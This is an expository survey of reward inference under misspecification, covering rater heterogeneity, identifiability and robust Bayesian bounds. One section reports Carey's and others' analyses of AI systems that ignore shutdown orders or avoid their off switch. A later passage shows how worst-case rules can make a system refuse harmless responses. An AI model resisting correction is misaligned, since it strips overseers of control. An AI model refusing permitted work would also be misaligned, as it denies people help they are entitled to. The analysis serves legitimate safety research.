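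The theorems of Skalse and Abate show that some true reward function would cause an error this large, not that a posterior will usually make one. The probability of such an error depends on which reward functions people really have. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 would give almost no probability to rewards like −197 and 200, which helps if people's rewards are moderate and hurts otherwise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes the reward implied by a behavioral model from the agent's own reward. When the model is wrong, the implied reward is still well defined, and one can estimate it accurately, but it may not be the agent's own.

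### Wrong assumptions about the available options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied how a full posterior over rewards is affected by a wrong model of the options a person chose from. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If the robot compares a reward of 1 for flashiness with a reward of −1, each purchase multiplies the odds in favor of 1 by 2.7, and five purchases multiply them by about 150. But if the shopper never saw the cheaper bag, the purchases are no evidence either way about this preference.

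Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, and a robot updated a uniform prior as if the person had chosen from a different set. The prior always included the true reward. The robot's regret was the true reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the person's options. Median regret was zero for every type of error, because the change in the posterior often did not alter the robot's plan.

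The exception was when the robot wrongly included the best option and also left out some options the person had. Average regret was then 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 when the robot included the best option but omitted nothing. The damage is greatest when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, the person had only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the posterior peaked at a reward function that favors long paths and lava.

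Some errors made the posterior too confident and others made it too cautious, so a wrong model does not always produce overconfidence. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and each set is equally likely to be the one the person chooses from or the one the robot assumes. They suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the most harmful type of error less likely. However, their random sets do not represent human biases. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal. The robot assumed a larger set than the real one and still did badly, with a regret of 0.67.

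Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem because the options are explicit. The problem returns if a rater skims one response and picks the other, because the model then treats the skimmed response as one the rater considered and rejected.

### Inferring preferences and irrationality together

One could try to avoid a wrong model of behavior by learning the model along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot determine both. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior.

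Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation, and show that the simplest ones include absurd ones:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions observed, and succeeds perfectly.
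- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails perfectly.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results depend on the programming language used to measure length, since a contrived language could give the sensible account a very short code. They therefore restrict their claims to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

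In the Bradley–Terry model, the choice probability $\sigma(\beta\,[r(y)-r(y')])$ stays the same if $\beta$ and $r$ both change sign. Suppose a modeler gives 99% probability to raters who tend to choose the better response ($\beta = 1$) and 1% to raters who tend to choose the worse one ($\beta = -1$), with a prior on rewards that is symmetric around zero. No number of comparisons will change these probabilities. If the data imply a reward difference of 2 under the first hypothesis, they imply −2 under the second, so the posterior standard deviation never falls below about 0.40. The usual model removes this uncertainty by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, a very reasonable assumption that comes from the modeler rather than the comparisons.

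Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and do not think their result makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that an algorithm could also use. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are already known, then learning directly how behavior maps to rewards. This replaces an assumption about human irrationality with the assumption that people behave similarly on tasks whose rewards are unknown.

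### Willingness to be corrected

Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human control also rely on reward uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximize a person's reward but isn't told what that reward is. If the person orders it to shut down, this is evidence that continuing would be harmful, which gives the system a reason to obey. Researchers call a system that accepts correction in this way corrigible. The supporting theorems assume the system has the correct posterior over the person's reward.

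*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 10%, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games the error coincides with $\theta = 1$ and the person loses 50, which contributes $-2.5$ to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative. An off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because it expects to gain at least 2 by continuing.

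The problem also arises with a wrong prior. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the system values the risky action correctly and assumes that the person gives random orders 1% of the time. Continuing is worthwhile if the probability that $\theta = 1$ is below 1 in 26. An order to shut down multiplies the odds that $\theta = 1$ by 199, so if the prior probability was below about 1 in 5,000, the system still concludes that the order was probably a mistake and continues. A posterior that has narrowed around the wrong reward would have the same effect.

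Carey then considers a system that must shut down on command. This requirement restores a positive expected value of 0.9, unless the system can avoid the state in which the switch works. Rewarding the system for shutting down can make it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch increases its reward even slightly. Carey recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the prior, the reward function or other parts of the system are wrong, and a system with no incentive to disable that module.

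*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later post, replies that misspecification is a real problem but that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. It adds that the guarantee can also fail if the game repeats, if the person is not fully rational, or if giving feedback has a downside. The post suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a system that accepts correction most of the time might still avoid the worst outcomes.

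*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about disobedience between Carey, who treats it as a defect, and Milli and colleagues, who see it as potentially useful because people sometimes give bad orders. More uncertainty would make a system more deferential, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much makes it perform poorly. According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm at that time gave systems an incentive to accept correction across a plausible range of simple examples.

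In a more recent approach, obedience does not depend on the posterior. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses separate utility functions for deference to people, preservation of the off switch, and the task reward, and weights them so that the task reward can never outweigh the safety goals. Nayebi proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in versions of the off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also proposes a way to construct goals that give an AI system no incentive to resist updates or shutdown.

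## What comparisons can reveal about a mixed population of raters

The theorems on reward inference mostly concern one person's behavior, but preference data for a language model usually come from many raters. The standard model assumes that all the raters share one reward function. If they don't, the comparisons may not reveal how they differ, and part of the reported uncertainty then depends on what the modeler assumes about the mix of raters.

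### Two populations with the same data

Suppose each rater compares responses A and B once. In one population, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, half the raters have a reward difference of 3 in favor of A and half have the same difference in favor of B, so each rater picks their own favorite 95% of the time. Both populations choose A half the time. With one label per rater, this rate is the only information in the data, so we can't tell the populations apart however many raters we sample.

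A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function gives an estimated reward difference of zero for both populations, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.06 after 1,000 comparisons. This is a fair description of the first population, but no rater in the second has a reward difference near zero.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes such a question with three numbers. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and $m$ is the average answer one rater would give if asked many times.

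- $\mu$ is the average of $m$ over all raters.
- $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ between raters, which they call persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of answers in which the rater would have declared a tie or abstained if the form had allowed it. They assume that a rater forced to choose then tosses a fair coin.

One anonymous label per rater determines $\mu$ and nothing more. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination satisfying

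$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fits the same data equally well. An even split ($\mu = 0$) may therefore come from noisy raters with no lasting differences ($\tau = 0$), from two firm camps ($\tau = 1$), or from raters who have no preference at all ($\alpha = 1$). A clear majority narrows the range less than one might expect. If raters choose A 70% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ can still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.84.

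How a developer should respond depends on which of the three explanations is right. The developer should average out noise, but firm camps among raters may justify personalized models. If raters lack preferences, the developer has reason to ask a better question.

### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated labels break the tie between noise and camps. Given the rater, two answers to the same question are independent with mean $m$, so the expected product of the two answers is $m^2$. Averaging over raters and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves the variance of $m$, which means that the covariance of the two answers equals $\tau$. In terms of disagreement rates,

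$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{one rater disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the first population, raters asked twice change their answer half the time, as often as two different raters disagree. In the second, they change it 9% of the time, which gives $\tau = 0.82$. A researcher who asked 20 raters twice would expect ten changed answers in the first population and about two in the second.

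Weaker divisions are much harder to measure. In one simulation, Saravanan and colleagues set a threshold of 0.15 for both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ and tried to classify questions whose true values were 0.02 or 0.35. For a single question, their theorem guarantees the right classification with 95% probability after about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single labels. This is a worst-case bound, and the simulated rule worked well with 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats per question, plus as many answers that allowed abstention. Most preference data sets collect far less than that on one question, so a modeler would have to pool questions and assume that certain questions divide people in the same way.

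The formula also assumes that raters do not remember their first answer. If indifferent raters recall it half the time and repeat it for consistency, they change their answer only 25% of the time, and the estimate of $\tau$ rises from 0 to 0.5 although they still have no preference.

### Recovering types of rater from many pairs

Most data sets contain many pairs, and the pattern across them might reveal things about the rater population that a single pair cannot. A Bradley–Terry mixture assumes a fixed number of rater types, each with its own rewards and its own share of the population. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that pairwise comparisons do not always identify such a mixture.

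The difficulty is easy to see when two types have opposite rewards. Suppose 70% of raters have a reward difference $z$ between two responses and 30% have $-z$. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$,

$$0.7\,\sigma(z) + 0.3\,\sigma(-z) \;=\; 0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(z) \;=\; 0.4\,\sigma(z) + 0.6\cdot\tfrac12 .$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 40% of raters have the reward difference $z$ and 60% toss a coin. Both populations have the same choice probabilities for every pair of responses and the same average reward, but the spread of rewards differs. If $z = 2$ for a response compared with a reference, the average is 0.8 in both, while the standard deviation between raters is 1.83 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives −1.03 or −0.18, depending on which population the modeler assumes.

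*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are exceptional when there are exactly two types and at least five items. For all rewards and shares outside a set of zero volume in the parameter space, the pairwise choice probabilities determine the whole mixture, except for which type is listed first. Counting equations suggests why five items are needed. With $n$ items, fixing one item's reward at zero for each type leaves $2(n-1)$ rewards and one share unknown, and each pair of items gives one equation. Four items give seven unknowns but only six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations.

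Enough equations don't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomials. They proved that if the system has the right number of solutions at one suitable point, it has that number almost everywhere, and checked one point by computer.

The theorem assumes exact probabilities for every pair. With finite data, mixtures close to an exception are nearly as troublesome as the exceptions. If two explanations differ by 0.01 in the probability they give to a choice, telling them apart takes around 10,000 comparisons of that pair. Groups of raters with nearly opposite views on a contested subject are quite plausible. Language-model data often include only two responses per prompt, well short of the five items the theorem needs. The modeler must then rely on features shared across prompts to connect the comparisons.

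### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about pairwise comparisons because they do not fix the number of types. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and let the weights follow any distribution across the population. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$, every comparison splits evenly whatever $\beta$ is. Opposite tastes are also not a special case here. If tastes follow a bell curve, every taste has some raters with the opposite one, and by the calculation above a modeler could replace some of these opposed raters with coin-tossers without changing any pairwise probability.

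Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses removes the ambiguity. Suppose there are two equally large camps of raters, one that assigns rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to the three responses and one that assigns −2, 0 and 2.

| Population | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two opposed camps | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Every pair still splits evenly in both populations, but asking each rater once for their favorite response is enough to reveal the camps, because hardly anyone picks the middle one.

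Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved the general theorem in an econometrics paper, *The Random Coefficients Logit Model is Identified* (2012), and Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for preference data. If each rater chooses once from at least three options, the choices of an unlimited number of raters determine the entire distribution of weights. This requires that the distribution's moments not grow too fast, that the features vary freely around zero, and that raters' tastes be independent of the responses they see. The last condition fails if, for example, raters choose which topics to judge. The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear and that choices follow the logistic model.

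Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater gave one answer, and an algorithm estimated the raters' types and trained a language model for each type. Switching from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap between the two methods remained even though three options made the types identifiable in principle.

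Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each rater. If a rater's comparisons vary in every feature direction and the choice probabilities are known, those probabilities determine the rater's weights. For a LLaMA 7B reward head, this would take at least 4,096 different comparisons per rater, and a single answer to each would still give only a noisy estimate of the probabilities.

### Hidden context

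When a modeler ignores the mixture and fits one reward function, the estimate differs from the average of the raters' rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of raters slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The majority gives the offensive response a reward of 1 and the minority gives it −10, while everyone gives the alternative 0.5. The offensive response's average reward is −0.1, so it should rank below the alternative. But raters choose it 56% of the time, so the fitted model gives it a reward about 0.24 higher than the alternative's.

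Lowering the minority's reward to −100 would barely change the comparisons, since they already reject the response nearly every time. A comparison records which response a rater prefers and only indirectly reflects how strongly they prefer it. *The Sign Estimator*, which studies the same problem, finds that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's values or the instructions the rater received. They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A Borda ranking of two responses can depend on a third. *Direct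 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* includes a case with two equally large groups:

| Response | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Average reward | Borda score without the third response | Borda score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

Adding a response that is nobody's favorite moves the first response ahead of the second, even though no rater has changed their opinion of either. The best single policy for a mixed population maximizes the average reward, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that learning this average requires extra information about the raters.

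Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for each response with a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts probabilities for a set of score levels. A wide distribution is meant to show that hidden context matters for that response. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the method to data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so a harmful but cooperative answer would please only the first group. Scoring responses by the low end of their distributions made the resulting system less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass its safety training.

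Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model a narrower kind of difference between raters in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They estimate the reward jointly with raters' rationality, meaning how reliably people choose the response with the higher reward, and derive confidence intervals for the reward that account for sampling error under that form of heterogeneity. If raters differ only in rationality, expressed as a positive inverse temperature, they all rank responses the same way. A model with that assumption would again estimate a reward difference of zero for two opposed camps, with a narrow interval around it.

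### Mean and variance in a Gaussian reward model

The version with a mean and a variance has an identifiability problem of its own. It assumes that the reward a rater assigns to response $y$ is Gaussian with mean $r(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. Here $s$ describes variation in judgments, so it does not shrink as data accumulate. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

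where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons leave the scale open as well as the zero point, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no probability.

Comparisons do not determine the scale of the rewards. Changing that scale can change which response wins under a variance penalty, but not under a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose one response has mean reward 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and another has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.2. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives 0.75 and 0.56, so the first wins. Halving all four numbers changes the scores to 0.44 and 0.64, so the second wins.

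If a prompt has only two responses, the formula contains only the sum of their variances, so we cannot tell from the comparison which response is contested. If the means are equal, the probability is one half whatever the variances are, so the Gaussian model cannot distinguish the indifferent population from the two camps either.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with anchors, labels that state whether a single response exceeds a fixed quality threshold. With two thresholds $t_1 < t_2$, let $q_k$ be the probability that the response's reward exceeds $t_k$, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then $r - t_k = s z_k$ for both thresholds, and solving the two equations gives

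$$s = \frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1 .$$

For example, the thresholds might be −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments place a response above the lower threshold and 16% above the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two responses would tie in a direct comparison, but the threshold judgments show that the second divides raters more, because the thresholds supply the zero point and the unit that comparisons lack.

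In their experiments, Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels automatically, using either an existing reward model called Skywork or a language model as judge. They used several data sets with split votes to train reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
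|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares as labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority vote as label | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Gaussian without anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, the predicted mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened the correlation. Half the anchor labels were enough to beat nearly all the baselines. The gains were smaller and less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where the ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref reached 59.3%, compared with 58.2% with the DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors.

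These gains are weak evidence that solving the identifiability problem caused the improvement, because none of the baselines received the extra labels, which add knowledge from a capable outside model. Each label comes from checking one score against two thresholds, so it is fixed for any given response and does not measure disagreement between people. A variance fitted to such labels partly measures how well the reward model can predict the outside scorer. The proof applies to human disagreement only if the anchors come from the same population of judgments as the comparisons.

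### How many types of rater there are

A modeler who uses a mixture must also decide how many types to allow. The Bayesian approach is to put a prior on the number and update it with the data. Miller and Harrison (2015) explain in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* that the posterior then concentrates on the true number for almost all parameter values, if the mixture is identifiable and each component has the right form.

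The second condition is fragile. In *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that if the form of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. The theorem applies when no finite mixture of the assumed components matches the data distribution exactly, but mixtures with enough components come arbitrarily close, so adding components can always reduce the remaining error.

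Whether the data favor an extra type of rater depends on the number of observations. Suppose one more type adds six parameters and reduces the KL divergence between the truth and the model by 0.001. The gain in log probability is about $0.001\,n$, while the usual approximation to the penalty for six parameters is $3\log n$. At 10,000 observations the gain is 10 and the penalty is 28, so the simpler model is favored. The two are equal at about 31,000 observations, and at 100,000 the gain is 100 and the penalty is 35. The same population would therefore appear to contain more types in a larger study. Cai and colleagues found this in gene-expression data, where the posterior was concentrated at each sample size, but on larger numbers of components as the sample grew. Capping the number does not help much, because the posterior typically concentrates at the cap.

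Raters probably do not fall into a few exact types, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences most likely lie on a continuum. The theorem requires an identifiable mixture, so it does not directly cover single pairwise labels. Those labels may not determine the number of types even when the model is correct.

In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) examine how much this matters at realistic sample sizes. In simulations and an application to gene expression, assuming the wrong component shape sometimes led to considerable overestimates of the number of components, but the resulting groups were often still interpretable. The estimated overall distribution can also converge to the true one while the estimated number of components keeps growing.

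Whether the extra types do harm depends on how a system uses them. Suppose 99% of raters give a response a reward of 1, and the model adds a spurious type with a 1% share and a reward of −5. The average falls only from 1 to 0.94, but the worst reward across types falls from 1 to −5. A method that protects the worst-off type is therefore much more sensitive to the number of types than one that uses the average, and a prior that discourages very small shares would affect it greatly.

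### Contested answers and unknown answers

If the standard deviation in a pessimistic score includes differences between raters, the score also penalizes responses whose average reward the model estimates accurately. The table shows the effect of subtracting one standard deviation from each of two responses with the same average reward.

| Response | Mean | Epistemic s.d. | S.d. between raters | Score, epistemic penalty | Score, total penalty |
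|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Contested | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.45 | −1.5 |

More labels would raise the unfamiliar response's score if its average did not fall, but they would not raise the contested response's score under the total penalty. An exploration rule based on total variance would keep sending the contested response to raters even though little is left to learn about it.

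Penalizing contested answers can be sensible, as the jailbreak experiment suggests, but it is a judgment about whose objections should count. The standard deviation is also a crude way to make that judgment. It is 3.3 both for a response that 90% of raters score at 1 and 10% at −10, and for one that 90% score at −1 and 10% at 10, even though the second might be of great value to a minority. Fang and colleagues found that scoring by lower quantiles led to better responses in best-of-n sampling, but they measured quality with a single gold reward model, which cannot measure what different groups of raters gain or lose.

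Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires data that identify the mixture, such as repeated labels, choices among three responses or suitable anchors. With only one pairwise label per rater, the modeler's assumption determines how the uncertainty is divided. In the evenly split example, a model with one shared reward function gives response A a pessimistic score of about −0.06 relative to B. A model that assumes two camps with reward differences of 3 and −3 fits the same labels equally well, but gives A a score of −3 when the penalty is on total variance.

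## Robust Bayes: bounds from a set of priors

In the evenly split example, two assumptions about the raters fitted the same labels but gave response A pessimistic scores of −0.06 and −3. A modeler who has no grounds for choosing between such assumptions can report both answers. In robust Bayesian analysis, the modeler states a class of reasonable priors, computes the posterior answer for each, and reports the range. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, and includes classes of likelihoods as well as priors.

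### The contamination class

Nobody can list every reasonable prior, so statisticians often start from one base prior $\pi_0$ and allow for a limited error in it:

$$\Gamma = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q \;:\; q \text{ any distribution}\}.$$

In the contamination class with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each prior is a mixture that gives 95% of the weight to the base prior and 5% to an arbitrary distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far the posterior probability of a set of parameter values can vary over this class.

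Let $A$ be the set of reward functions under which a given response is harmful. Write $L(r)$ for the likelihood of the comparisons under reward function $r$, $m_0$ for the average of $L$ over the base prior, and $p_0$ for the posterior probability of $A$ under the base prior. For a contaminated prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid \text{data}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0\,p_0 + \varepsilon\int_A L\,dq}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0 + \varepsilon\int L\,dq}.$$

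Any probability that $q$ places outside $A$ adds only to the denominator. Probability inside $A$ adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which raises a fraction below 1. The worst $q$ therefore puts everything on the harmful reward function that fits the data best. If its likelihood is $R$ times $m_0$, the upper bound is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon R}{(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon R}.$$

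Suppose the base posterior gives a 2% probability that the response is harmful, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| $R$, fit of the best harmful reward relative to the base prior's average | Upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.84 |

The lower bound instead puts the contamination on the best-fitting harmless reward function. If that function fits ten times better than the base prior's average, the probability of harm falls only from 0.020 to 0.013. When the base posterior is small, changing the distrusted 5% of the prior can raise it a lot but lower it very little.

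Berger and Berliner also discuss choosing the single prior in the class that makes the data most probable. This is a form of empirical Bayes and, like tuning the prior precision by marginal likelihood, it provides no information about features that never varied in the comparisons.

### Why the range stays wide without data

When the comparisons are informative about a question, the answer barely depends on which prior in the class is used. One example is whether the reward for citing a source is negative in the one-parameter model, where raters chose the sourced response in 80 of 100 comparisons. Among reward functions that give citing sources zero or negative reward, the best-fitting one makes the data about 200 million times less probable than the best fit overall. Under every prior in the class with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the posterior probability of a negative reward is below one in 100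 million.

Response B in the two-feature example differs because it relies on a feature that no comparison tested. Suppose B is harmful if the weight of feature 2 is below −2.05. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 gives this a probability of 2%, and comparisons of feature 1 don't change it. If the modeler doubts only the prior on the weight of feature 2, $R$ is exactly 1, and the probability that B is harmful has a range of 0.019 to 0.069 however many of these comparisons are added.

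The range even grows if the contamination can take any form. The table shows the case where raters prefer the response with more of feature 1 in 74% of comparisons.

| Comparisons of feature 1 | $R$ | Upper bound on the probability that B is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 76 | 0.80 |

The worst contamination combines a harmful weight for feature 2 with exactly the right weight for feature 1. The base prior spreads its probability over many weights for feature 1, most of which the data refute, so the contamination predicts the comparisons much better than the base prior does and gains posterior probability. The harmful weight for feature 2 therefore also becomes more probable, although nothing in the data supports it. When new data widen the range in this way, statisticians call it dilation.

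A modeler can limit the effect by ruling out implausible contaminations. Sivaganesan and Berger computed posterior ranges for contaminations with a single peak, and for those that are also symmetric. In the example, if the contamination treats the two weights as independent and its distribution for the first has a single peak at zero, as the base prior's does, the contamination can no longer concentrate on the best-fitting weight. The upper bound then falls from 0.30 to about 0.15 at 100 comparisons, and it stays below 0.20 however many comparisons are added. Most of this reduction comes from the assumption about the shape of the prior for feature 1, a feature that has no bearing on whether B is harmful.

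### Acting on a set of beliefs

A range of probabilities does not say what to do. The usual rule chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \;\min_{P \in K}\; \mathbb{E}_P[\,r(a)\,],$$

where $K$ is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1. A credal set does. If the probability of red may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for either color is 0.4, and a bet that pays \$100 is worth \$40. The adversary that Hahami and colleagues used to derive their effective reward is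 a relative of this rule, with a price on distortion in place of a fixed set.

The worst-case rule can make a system refuse too much. Suppose a response is worth 1 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, while refusing to answer is worth 0. Answering is better whenever the probability of harm is below 1 in 11. At the base posterior of 0.02, answering is worth 0.78 on average. With $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, its worst-case value is 0.24, so the system still answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the value is −0.30, so the system refuses. The system starts refusing at $\varepsilon \approx 0.07$, or below 0.01 if $R = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it refuses every response that is harmful under some reward function with nonzero likelihood.

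Critics object that the size of the set is itself an assumption. The refusal example supports this objection, because the comparisons give no basis for choosing between 0.05 and 0.10. A modeler who replaces one prior with a class of priors makes a weaker assumption, which is easier to defend, but the decision may still depend on it.

One response is to use the data to determine how wide the set is. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) keep every distribution whose likelihood is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one's. They evaluate the likelihood on training examples similar to the new input, so the set is large where there are few such examples. On increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, their sets grew markedly as accuracy fell, while those of earlier methods hardly grew.

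They also simulated a car that could take either a long, safe route or a short one through hazardous cells, where about 27% of drives ended in a crash. A planner that guarded against the worst outcomes but relied on point estimates took the short route when its data contained no crash. The planner that used credal sets never crashed, no matter how few observations of the hazard it had.

The level $\alpha$ is still a choice, though. After ten crash-free crossings of a cell, the set contains every crash probability up to $1-\alpha^{1/10}$. This limit is 26% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.5% for $\alpha = 0.95$.

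### Agents that learn with sets

Kosoy's imprecise bandits extend the worst-case rule to repeated decisions. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and each arm gives rewards drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. In Kosoy's version, each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it in every round. The agent only has to model the limits within which the reward can vary, not everything that affects it.

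Kosoy proves that for certain linear classes of problems, total regret after $N$ rounds grows only about as fast as $\sqrt N$, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward it could have guaranteed had it known the credal sets. This standard is weaker than the usual one. For example, if one arm guarantees 0.4 and another guarantees only 0.3 but actually pays 0.7 every time, an agent that always earns 0.4 has no regret.

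Infra-Bayesianism is a broader theory of learning with sets of beliefs, developed for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent based on it, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the agent's set is a probability distribution with a scale factor and an offset. When an observation rules out some course of events, the update adds to the offset the value the agent would have received there. Ordinary conditioning would discard that value, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. With a single member in the set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

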